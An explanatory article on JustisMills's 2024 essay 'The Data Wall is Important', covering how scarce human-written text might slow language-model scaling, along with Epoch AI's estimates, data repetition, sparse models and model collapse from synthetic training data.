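# "The Data Wall is Important": JustisMills's 2024 argument that scarce text could slow AI scaling

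## The post and the argument it answered

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people have written, and each new generation has needed more of it. The *data wall* is the point at which a shortage of fresh human-written text keeps larger training runs from improving models as much as they did before. In *The Data Wall is Important*, JustisMills (2024) argued that AI companies were close to that point, that outsiders could not know whether the companies would find a substitute in time, and that people who forecast steady, rapid progress were ignoring the problem. He posted the essay, which is well under a thousand words, on June 10, 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where people discussed the prospects and dangers of advanced AI long before chatbots became popular.

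### Why bigger models need more text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, units that average about 0.8 of an English word. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's *parameters*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. A model that predicts well must have learned grammar, many facts and some ability to follow a line of reasoning. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues any text a user gives it. Base models are awkward to use, so companies train them further to answer questions and follow instructions.

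*Scaling* means improving models by making them larger, training them on more text and using more *compute*, the amount of calculation, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model is trained on. With a fixed amount of compute, a company can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked out the best balance in a study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* (2024) summarizes the result: the best number of tokens and the best number of parameters each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for about ten times more text.

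Companies cannot order more human writing the way they order more chips. *Will we run out of data?*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, presents this as a key question for forecasting, since the supply of chips is growing fast and the stock of human text is finite. The worry was already familiar in 2024. A widely read post called "Chinchilla's wild implications" had argued that text would soon become the bottleneck, and Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* had estimated that high-quality text would run out around the middle of 2024.

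### Aschenbrenner's forecast

JustisMills wrote the post within days of the publication of *Situational Awareness*, a much longer and more confident work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which was his working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that accepting this forecast "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph."

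The lines show *effective compute*, which combines the amount of calculation with how efficiently a model uses it. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the calculation counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. Aschenbrenner estimated that compute in leading training runs and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude (factor of ten) a year, or a little over threefold. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, both OpenAI models, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, and in his comparison the models went from preschooler to smart high-schooler. He expected another 3 to 6 orders in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 5. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", the further training and tools that turn a base model into a chatbot and, he expected, would turn the chatbot into an agent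 able to work alone for weeks. A second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then produce something like an expert coworker.

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 orders of magnitude is somewhat higher than his own trends imply. Two trends of half an order of magnitude a year add up to 4 orders of magnitude in four years. Getting to 5 requires companies to increase physical compute a thousandfold by the end of 2027, which he thought plausible, instead of the hundredfold he thought very likely.

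A section of the chapter headed "The data wall" discusses Llama 3, a Meta model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, held more than 100 trillion tokens, but simply removing duplicates left about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner inferred that Llama 3 was already using "basically all the data". That overstates the share, since 15 trillion is half of 30 trillion, but the difference matters little to his forecast. By the Chinchilla rule, twice the text supports about four times the compute, while a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in compute requires ten to thirty times the text. Repeating the same text helps only for a while. Without something new, he wrote, progress would level off "despite the massive investments".

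Aschenbrenner nevertheless expected the labs to get past the shortage of text. He noted that people in the industry were optimistic, and quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had said on a podcast, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker." He also compared training a model to studying a dense mathematics textbook. A model skims the book once at great speed, while a student reads a few pages, thinks them over, talks to friends, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. If labs could build some of that into training, models might learn far more from the same text. Labs had had little reason to try while text was plentiful, but now they would put billions of dollars and their best people into it. Because much of the internet is junk, he added, a method for producing good training material might do more than keep the trend going. Finally, he argued that deep learning,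 the family of methods behind these models, had already overcome every barrier that skeptics had predicted.

Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might still matter as much as the internet did without becoming AGI. He wrote that the data problem put large error bars on the forecast in both directions. But his range of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude is based only on hardware and algorithms and doesn't account for the supply of text. The possible shortage of data reappears near the end of the chapter as one of several caveats, shortly after the sentence "We are on course for AGI by 2027."

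### The argument of the post

*The Data Wall is Important* does not mention Aschenbrenner by name. Its first footnote, however, recommends a linked analysis and tells readers to search there for the heading "The data wall", and the position that JustisMills attacks, "just trust the straight line on the graph", echoes Aschenbrenner's wording. His argument has five steps:

1. The best models have already trained on close to all the high-quality text there is.
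2. More compute, better algorithms and better software around a model all help, but at the margin good data matters most.
3. No lab has publicly shown a way around the shortage. Outsiders have only rumors.
4. Optimism from the companies is weak evidence, because they would project it whether or not they had a solution.
5. Anyone who simply extends the line therefore ignores one of the inputs that produced it, and that input is running out.

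JustisMills relied on the footnoted analysis for how much text the models had used, so his main factual premise came from the forecast he was disputing. When a commenter asked whether he also meant images and video, he said he meant mostly public text and didn't know how much video transcripts would add. The post says that "great datasets are king" but gives no evidence that data is especially important. The view was common enough. The blogger Dynomight, asked to imagine sending a single idea back to 2005 to speed up AI, chose "brute-force", meaning throwing as much data as possible at the problem.

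JustisMills reached a modest conclusion, describing two possible worlds. In one, the trend is stronger than the shortage, and "a new treasure trove of data appears in time". In the other, no trove appears, and AI is near the inflection of an S-curve, the point at which growth begins to slow. He assigned no probability to either and named no date by which the answer would be clear. A piece in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology drew a bolder conclusion from the same shortage, citing signs that developers had reached the limit of high-quality data and giving "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

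JustisMills bet that the world would still look quite different in five years even if there was a data wall. Companies could keep improving models at about GPT-4's level and give them better tools and *scaffolding*, software that lets a model plan and carry out a task in steps. He thought this would be enough to cause "massive economic activity" and, unless governments stepped in, changes in the job market. This is close to what Aschenbrenner expected if progress stalled.

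### How much company confidence is worth

Aschenbrenner and JustisMills agreed on most of the facts. Both thought that the leading models had used most of the good text, that pretraining as companies then practiced it would run into trouble, and that labs were working on alternatives but the public had seen no proof of success. Both also accepted that models could in principle learn from much less text, since people do. They disagreed about the mood inside the companies, which Aschenbrenner counted as a reason for optimism, while JustisMills thought outsiders could learn almost nothing from it.

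He offered two explanations for the companies' confidence. Perhaps some of the cleverest people in the world were working on the problem and had all but solved it. Or perhaps the companies needed to keep money coming in, so they told the public and their own staff that they could overcome any obstacle. He pointed out that startups have been known to fake a feature first and build it once customers show interest. Competition makes this more tempting, because if OpenAI sounds confident and Anthropic does not, investors and large customers will go to OpenAI. Companies may also take their confidence from one another, in which case three confident firms are little more evidence than one.

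Probability theory gives a simple form of this argument. Confident talk should raise an outsider's odds that a lab has a solution by the ratio

P(confident talk | solution) ÷ P(confident talk | no solution).

If a company with a solution would sound confident 95 percent of the time and a company without one 85 percent of the time, confidence is about 1.12 times as likely from a company with a solution. Someone who started out 50 percent sure that a company had a solution should then move to about 53 percent after hearing it sound confident. The argument depends on companies without a solution sounding confident often. JustisMills supported that assumption with general knowledge of how startups behave and gave no evidence about these particular companies.

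A third explanation, which he leaves out, fits the public record better than either of his two. Amodei may have sincerely believed, without having a finished method, that the problem would not stop progress. He did not say that Anthropic had solved it. He guessed that it would not stop progress because there were "many different ways to do it". Since he sees unpublished experiments, his guess is some evidence, though weaker than a result.

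Secrecy weakens the point that no lab had shown a solution. A commenter on the post argued that promising work probably existed, but that outsiders should not expect to hear convincing details because companies would guard them as an advantage over rivals. Aschenbrenner likewise noted that labs no longer published such results. If a lab would keep a solution secret, its silence is about as weak as evidence as its optimism. This supports JustisMills's claim that outsiders could not tell which scenario they were in, but it gives no reason to think the pessimistic one is more likely.

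Another commenter doubted that the incentives were as strong as Aschenbrenner supposed. The commenter argued that a company that shifted its effort from products to solving the data wall would lose users in the meantime, and that competitors would presumably copy its solution as soon as it worked. Someone asked whether the prediction about copying assumed very effective corporate espionage. The commenter conceded that it was based on what had happened in the past, and that labs had since become more secretive.

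Trouble inside a company can also leak to outsiders. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* quotes press coverage from later in 2024 reporting that an OpenAI model called Orion did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on, and that three leading companies were getting diminishing returns from very expensive efforts to build new models. These reports suggest that the general optimism of that spring was a poor guide to how the next round of models would turn out, though they do not show that anyone had been insincere.

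JustisMills answered Aschenbrenner's reasons other than insider opinion unevenly. He granted that the human brain proves better learning from less data is possible in theory, but people can know that something is possible without knowing how long it will take to find. In a footnote, he objected to the idea that models might generate their own training material, as chess programs do by playing against themselves, because a predictor of human text has no equivalent of winning the game. He did not respond to the argument from deep learning's record of proving skeptics wrong. A fair reply is that Aschenbrenner's examples were mostly tasks that people had said models would not manage, and success at those tasks while text was plentiful is weak evidence about what happens when text runs short. On MATH, for example, a test of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, the best models went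 from about 5 percent correct in 2021 to 50 percent a year later and then to over 90.

### The April version

In an earlier post, *LLMs seem (relatively) safe*, published on April 26, JustisMills (2024) argued that large language models (LLMs) were less dangerous than the AI people had feared some years before, partly because they are self-limiting. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, could produce new games for as long as it had computing power. Language models need human writing, and nobody can greatly increase the supply of it in the short run. At that point he saw the shortage as partly good news, because it made a sudden leap to superhuman ability less likely.

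In that post, but not in the June one, JustisMills also supposed, without claiming to know, that the leading models had trained on perhaps 5 percent of the publicly available text that was not garbage. On that assumption, companies could expand their datasets 20-fold, but not 1,000-fold, with enough tedious work, such as transcribing videos and cleaning up old mailing lists, though the returns would fall along the way.

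By the Chinchilla rule, 20 times the text supports about 400 times the compute. Aschenbrenner expected physical compute to grow between a hundredfold and a thousandfold by the end of 2027. So if the April guess was right and the added text was as good as the old, the supply could have lasted through most of his forecast period. The June post sounds more urgent because it counts only high-quality text, nearly all of which was in use. Both statements can be true if most of the remaining 95 percent is poor, though much then depends on how poor it is. JustisMills did not compare the two figures. When a commenter argued that private collections of web pages might hold ten times as much as the public one, he wrote that the reply "did change my mind somewhat", but added that a factor of ten still left the field close to the wall if scaling went on at such speed.

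In April he was already skeptical of substitutes for human text. He thought text written by a model would repeat and enlarge that model's blind spots, and talk of a solution sounded "like hype" to him, though he allowed that an unpublished one might exist. A commenter objected that the shortage limits only pretraining, since a model can also learn by attempting tasks and receiving a score. JustisMills replied that human feedback was even scarcer than human text, and that as far as he knew such training was only a small part of the total. Another commenter accepted the limit but argued that a technology so constrained could not stay in the lead for long. This commenter expected that, unless people paused development first, labs would either find a way around the shortage or move on to a different kind of AI, which would probably be less safe.

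### The straw-man objection

Under the June post, one commenter shared a joke image that mocked extending the graph in Aschenbrenner's essay. Another replied that critics of "straight line go up" thinking were attacking a straw man, since forecasters who extend trends also expect diminishing returns eventually, and the only real question is when. The commenter argued that nobody had a good answer to that, but that extrapolation had a decent record, since someone who used it in 2020 to predict the state of AI in 2024 would have done well. The commenter therefore thought it reasonable to bet on three more years of the same, particularly with a plausible account of where the electricity and other inputs would come from.

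The first commenter disagreed, saying that the image was not an argument against every forecast of growth, but that the case for growth often did amount to "look, it's been going up", with some mumbling about self-play and synthetic data (text that models write for training). The other commenter replied that outsiders would expect to hear only mumbling, since the labs kept their methods secret.

The objection is correct as a defense of Aschenbrenner, who had a whole section on the data wall and said outright that progress might stall. It is weaker against JustisMills, who never claimed that forecasters believe in endless growth. He argued that a line fitted to years of plentiful text is weak evidence about years of scarce text. Pointing out that every trend bends at some point does not answer this, and neither does citing a good record from 2020 to 2024, when text had not yet run short.

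The objection is stronger when put as a demand for a date. Scott Alexander made that demand in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), published on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that anyone who predicts that a trend will flatten before a particular level should either supply a model of what drives it or use a rule for complete ignorance, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dated the scaling era from 2019, which gave it about seven more years on average and a 22 percent chance of ending within two. The same formula, applied in June 2024 to a trend about five and a half years old, gives about a 40 percent chance of a break before the end of 2027. By that standard, Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible" was defensible and his "on course" was too strong. JustisMills had named a mechanism that could break the trend, which the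 rule does not take into account. But he would have needed an estimate of how much usable text remained to say whether the break would come before 2027 or well after it, and his June post did not give one.

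## How much usable text there is, and how far it stretches

Epoch AI published an estimate of the remaining text on June 6, 2024, four days before the post, and a commenter linked to it. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that if training sets kept growing at their past rate, the largest would match the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

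### Epoch AI's count

Epoch AI estimated that Google's index held 250 billion web pages. An average page held about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the index came to roughly 500 trillion tokens. Common Crawl held about 130 trillion. The page count is the least certain of these numbers and could plausibly be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

Much of that text is useless for training. There is no agreed measure of quality, so Epoch AI relied on experiments in which researchers filtered web text and tested the resulting models. It concluded that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of the text without losing much performance. It then multiplied the figure by about three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. The two adjustments largely cancel out, so the headline figure of 300 trillion usable tokens represents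 something like 50 to 200 trillion different tokens of decent text, each used several times.

The largest training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would grow to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Epoch AI combined this trend with a second projection based on the expected growth of compute.

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast that good text would run out by 2024 assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that repeating text did little harm, which raised it another two to five times. These findings moved the forecast to 2028 without anyone discovering a new source of text, and the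 new date depends just as heavily on what developers know how to do with existing text.

Epoch AI also looked at other ways to get human text. Private messages and closed social media platforms might hold enough to delay the shortage by about a year and a half, if companies could get past the legal and privacy problems. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

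### From text to compute

How long a given amount of text lasts depends on how much compute it can absorb. The Chinchilla study put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula for training compute, this gives:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

tokens ≈ 20 × parameters

compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would therefore suit a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 300 trillion would suit a run 400 times larger. Developers often depart from the rule by *overtraining*, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. Epoch AI calculated that the text would run out in 2027 if developers used five times the rule's number of tokens per parameter, or in 2025 if they used a hundred times the rule's number.

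The squared term matters for the exchange about private collections of web pages. The commenter who thought these might hold ten times as much as Common Crawl was thinking of Google's, and added that AI companies also run their own crawlers. Someone else guessed that the pages missing from Common Crawl were mostly junk, because people who put effort into writing also make it easy to find. The first commenter replied that the extra pages need not be worse, because a crawler's coverage depends on which pages it starts from. The commenter's example was the Internet Archive, which has better Chinese coverage than Common Crawl because it chose better starting points.

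JustisMills answered that even ten times the text would leave the wall close. But that much text supports a hundred times the compute. Epoch AI has found that the compute in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). At four to five times a year, a hundredfold increase takes about three years, so a wall in mid-2024 would have moved to mid-2027. That is still close by most standards, but the delay covers most of the period Aschenbrenner was forecasting. The factor of ten may be too generous, though. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google's index is about four times the size of Common Crawl, and four times the text would delay the wall by a little under two years.

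### Repeating the text

Another commenter thought the worry was misplaced because developers can repeat text, and about four passes (*epochs*) over the same text are as good as having four times as much. Since training compute grows with the square of the amount of text, public text alone would be enough for training runs costing $100 billion, and companies would run out of money first. The commenter saw the data wall as mostly a question of how to learn more from each unit of compute, which would be worth answering even if text were unlimited.

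The commenter relied on a 2023 study led by Niklas Muennighoff. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain its formula. If a developer has U different tokens and makes R extra passes after the first, the training is worth as much as one pass over

U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

tokens of fresh text, where R* is a constant fitted to experiments. The first repeat counts almost in full, later ones count for less, and the total can never exceed 1 + R* times the original text. Epoch AI took the maximum gain from the study to be somewhere between 3 and 15 times. If it is 15, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the text and sixteen passes about ten times.

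Later experiments were less favorable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared models that repeated their text with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. On their main grid, a token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of a fresh one. But in separate runs on a billion tokens, repeated tokens averaged only 59 to 81 percent of the value of fresh ones over four passes, so four passes were worth about as much as one pass over three times as much text. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. The 2023 formula cannot describe such cases because, under it, extra passes never make a model worse.

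The harm comes from *overfitting*, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models overfit faster on a fixed amount of text. But with 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that made three passes over the text clearly beat a 700-million-parameter model that made ten.

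The commenter was right that training on the same text more than once delays the shortage, but perhaps only by a year and a half. Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition.

### Why sparse models need more text

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post from May 2025, gave a reason to think the text would run out sooner than the Chinchilla rule implies. Many recent models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router picks a few experts to use. The rest are inactive, so the compute needed to process a token depends only on the active parameters. This lets developers build a much larger model for the same compute. But all of its parameters still have to learn from text, and each expert trains only on the tokens the router sends it.

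The post cites measurements from January 2025 of the best number of tokens per active parameter. This number is about three times as high when one parameter in eight is active as it is for a *dense* model, which always uses all its parameters, and about six times as high when one in 32 is active. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure, was best for its largest Llama 3 model. Multiplying that by six suggests 240 tokens per active parameter for a model with one parameter in 32 active, or 7.5 tokens per parameter if the idle ones are counted.

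At that ratio, the run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP that JustisMills expected 2026 data centers to make possible would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion under the original Chinchilla rule. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion, and JustisMills doubted that anyone could reach that by repeating 100 trillion tokens fourteen times.

Even the 2026 run would need ten passes over a set of 40 trillion tokens, about the largest that any developer had disclosed. Whether ten passes are too many is hard to say. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about

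2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes. That is about ten passes at 240 tokens per parameter, but between four and five at 7.5. Their models were all dense, so the experiments don't show whether active or total parameters matter for a sparse one.

A commenter on the post doubted that the repetition results would hold for such large collections. The 2023 experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and a set of 40 trillion already contains the same facts many times in different words, so another pass might add very little. Others replied that ordinary scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, and that a huge collection still contains many things that appear only once in a hundred billion tokens, which a model needs to see more often before it learns them. Nobody in the exchange had test results for a collection that large.

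### Plenty of compute, little text

By 2025, researchers had begun to ask how well a model could do if compute were free and only text were scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount, and looked for the lowest prediction error they could reach on unseen text. The standard approach of making more passes over the text and using bigger models soon led to overfitting. They got better results with much stronger *weight decay*, a constant pull of the parameters toward zero that discourages memorization. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, called *ensembling*, also helped.

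Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two combined. That figure assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard approach would with 3.75 times as much text. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model they trained on the output of eight others kept 83 percent of the gain from ensembling.

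Several groups built on this in 2026:

- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this was worth about 1.3 times as much text.
- Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, saved up to several hundred versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during long training on 100 million tokens, had each learn partly from the one before, and combined their predictions. They reported a gain of 12.9 times over a simple baseline, though a well-tuned ensemble already reached about 10.
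- Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that updating the model after smaller batches of text delays overfitting. With this and other changes, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for 32 passes over a billion tokens, up from 8.

If a fivefold gain held at full scale, it would allow 25 times the compute under the Chinchilla rule, or about two years of growth. Kim and colleagues saw similar gains in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predicted that the gains would persist, but the largest models train on more than 20,000 times as much text. Training time could also become a limit before text does, because small batches have to run one after another and extra chips help only a little. Min calculated that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 214 passes over the data to get close to its best performance, which would take 22.6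 years on about 6,000 chips. She calls the figure illustrative because it lies far outside the range of her experiments.

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training them on 100 million tokens of real text. With total compute held equal, repeating the real text instead gave lower prediction error than starting with any of the artificial sequences they tested.

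### What developers disclose

The published sizes of training sets rose quickly and then stopped rising. Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024. A year later, Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and Meta 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek reported 32 to 33 trillion for the V4 models it released in April 2026. At the growth rate Epoch AI had measured, the largest sets would have passed 80 trillion by then.

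This is roughly what one would expect from JustisMills's premise. If 10 to 40 percent of Common Crawl is good enough to use, it contains 13 to 52 trillion good tokens, and the disclosed sets fall in the upper half of that range. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the shortage as already present, stating that leading developers have more compute than they can use on distinct, high-quality web text.

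However, all these figures come from companies that release their models for anyone to download, and the totals may include repeated or model-generated text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their totals. Epoch AI could only infer totals for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra from estimates of compute, which suggested about 13 trillion tokens each. A company with its own crawler, or with Google's index, may have far more text.

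### The pause in pretraining

By late 2024, AI developers seemed to have hit the data wall. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collected the evidence that November. OpenAI's Orion improved on earlier models by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI employees and other researchers named a shortage of high-quality text as one cause, and said that adding text from older models made the new one too much like them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had leveled off. As Obsolete pointed out, this was a convenient belief for him because he was by then running a company with much less money than its rivals.

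GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. GPT-5, released that summer, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the training that comes after pretraining. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

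Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also cites a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that this would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason gave similar improvements at a fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

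These explanations fit the numbers better than a simple shortage of text. *Slowdown After 2028* puts GPT-4.5 at perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinchilla rule calls for about 32 trillion tokens at that size, and even a very sparse model would need only about 110 trillion, or three passes over the largest disclosed sets. So there was probably enough text overall. Good text of particular kinds may still have been scarce, which would fit the reports that Orion was weak at coding. If more pretraining had become a poor investment partly because the best text was used up, the shortage would have contributed to the shift toward reasoning but would not have stopped scaling by itself.

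Pretraining seems to have started growing again in 2026, sooner than You expected. An estimate in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* puts both Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on how many chips each company probably had. The case is weaker for Spud, which OpenAI released as GPT-5.5, because other observers thought it was about the size of GPT-4.5 with much more reasoning training added. If the estimate for Mythos is right, its pretraining run was about three times the size of GPT-4.5's, while the stock of web text was growing by only about 3 percent a year. Anthropic could have done this by repeating text, collecting more of it, or having models write it.

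## Training on text written by models

A model can write as much text as its owner will pay for, so the most obvious way around a shortage of human writing is to train models on text that models write. JustisMills argued against this in the second footnote of *The Data Wall is Important*. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that people say "fiddle dee dee" all the time for no reason. It will use the phrase in the text it writes, and the next model, trained on that text, will learn that the phrase is normal and use it even more. He thought "all failure modes" would grow in the same way, so training on model-written text might make models worse.

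### How a habit grows

The footnote gives no numbers, but an invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the first model is trained on human text, and every model uses the phrase 1.5 times as often as it appears in that model's training text. The table shows how common the phrase becomes in the training text of later models, with the rate in human text set to 1.

| What each new model trains on | After one round | After five rounds | In the long run |
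|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 1.5 | 7.6 | Keeps multiplying |
| All earlier text plus an equal-sized batch of new output each round | 1.25 | 1.96 | Keeps growing, slowly |
| One-third output, two-thirds fresh human text | 1.17 | 1.32 | Settles at 1.33 |

If a fraction λ of each training set comes from the previous model, and every model multiplies the phrase by g, its frequency settles at

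(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − λg)

as long as λg is less than 1. With g at 1.5, there is a ceiling only if less than two-thirds of the text is synthetic. A worse habit, one that triples each round, escapes once synthetic text makes up a third. And even below the ceiling the habit does some harm. In the one-third mixture the final model says "fiddle dee dee" at twice the human rate, compared with 1.5 times for a model that trained on human text alone.

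The same arithmetic applies to anything a model produces too rarely. If each model uses a word two-thirds as often as it should, the word falls to 13 percent of its human frequency after five closed rounds, but only to about 86 percent in the one-third mixture.

OpenAI later had a real case of this kind. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses and two-thirds of its uses of "goblin", but the habit spread to other responses. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the word, the company reuses model answers as training examples, and the next model uses the word more readily. The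 training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and some of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

This case supports the footnote's account of how a habit spreads, although here the habit began with a badly designed reward. It also shows a way to stop such a habit, since OpenAI removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. But goblins are easy to notice, and a subtler flaw could spread for much longer before anyone looked for it.

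### Model collapse

Six weeks after the post, *Nature* published the best-known study of this problem, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024). It used the term *model collapse* for the loss of quality and variety when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. The researchers further trained a small Meta model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token passage, and the next model trained on those continuations instead of the articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled architectural history, the fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in every round,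 performance fell only slightly.

Collapse can happen even without a bad habit like the one in the footnote. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a model that reproduces frequencies exactly writes half a million documents. The fact will probably be missing from all of them, in which case the next model cannot learn it. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of such rare material early collapse, and they call it late collapse when the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original text. They proved that in a simple closed loop, even with models that copy frequencies exactly, one outcome eventually replaces all the others.

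Rare knowledge also limits how much synthetic text can help when it is mixed with human text. In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) analyzed a case in which synthetic text covers common knowledge but omits everything below a certain frequency. Error falls quickly at first, levels off, and falls again only once the training set contains enough human text to teach the rare material. If a third of the text is human, reaching that last stage takes three times as many tokens as with human text alone, because the synthetic text doesn't help the model get there. For anyone hoping to get past the data wall, this is a more direct problem than the jackrabbit example, because it arises without any collapse.

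### How much human text is enough

AI companies have no reason to throw away their human text after each generation of models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that the error stays bounded when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the conflicting ways researchers use the term "model collapse", notes that this probably holds even as the human share of the growing dataset shrinks toward zero.

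Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved a related result for a much simpler problem, estimating the center and spread of a bell curve. Each round adds a batch of samples, some real and some from the latest estimate, and the new estimate uses all the data without knowing which samples are real. The estimates converge on the truth exactly when the sum, over all rounds, of

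(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

grows without limit. With equal batches, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, and the sum of 1/t is infinite. Any fixed share of fresh real data is therefore enough, however small. Convergence is as fast as it can be, up to a constant factor, if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and slows down as the synthetic share rises above that.

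However, the theorem does not resolve the footnote's concern, because the estimated center in this model is wrong only by chance, and those errors average out over time. "Fiddle dee dee" is a systematic error, repeated in the same direction every round, and in the one-third mixture it stays at 1.33 forever.

Other researchers think that mixing only delays the damage, or that it takes far more human text than most people suppose. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a survey, concluded that keeping real data slows collapse but does not fully prevent it. *Position* quotes a stronger claim from "Strong Model Collapse", that mixing generally fails unless nearly all the synthetic data eventually disappears from the training set. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue that an earlier estimate of the necessary human share was too low because it used a measure of distance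 that barely reflects differences when there are many possible outcomes. With a better measure, they suggest a ratio of human to synthetic data that grows slightly faster than the number of outcomes to the power 2.5. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that would mean nearly six trillion human tokens for every synthetic one, if the unstated constant is about one. But the theorem shows only that such a ratio is enough to guarantee stability, not that a lower one leads to collapse, so it is weak evidence that ordinary mixtures are dangerous.

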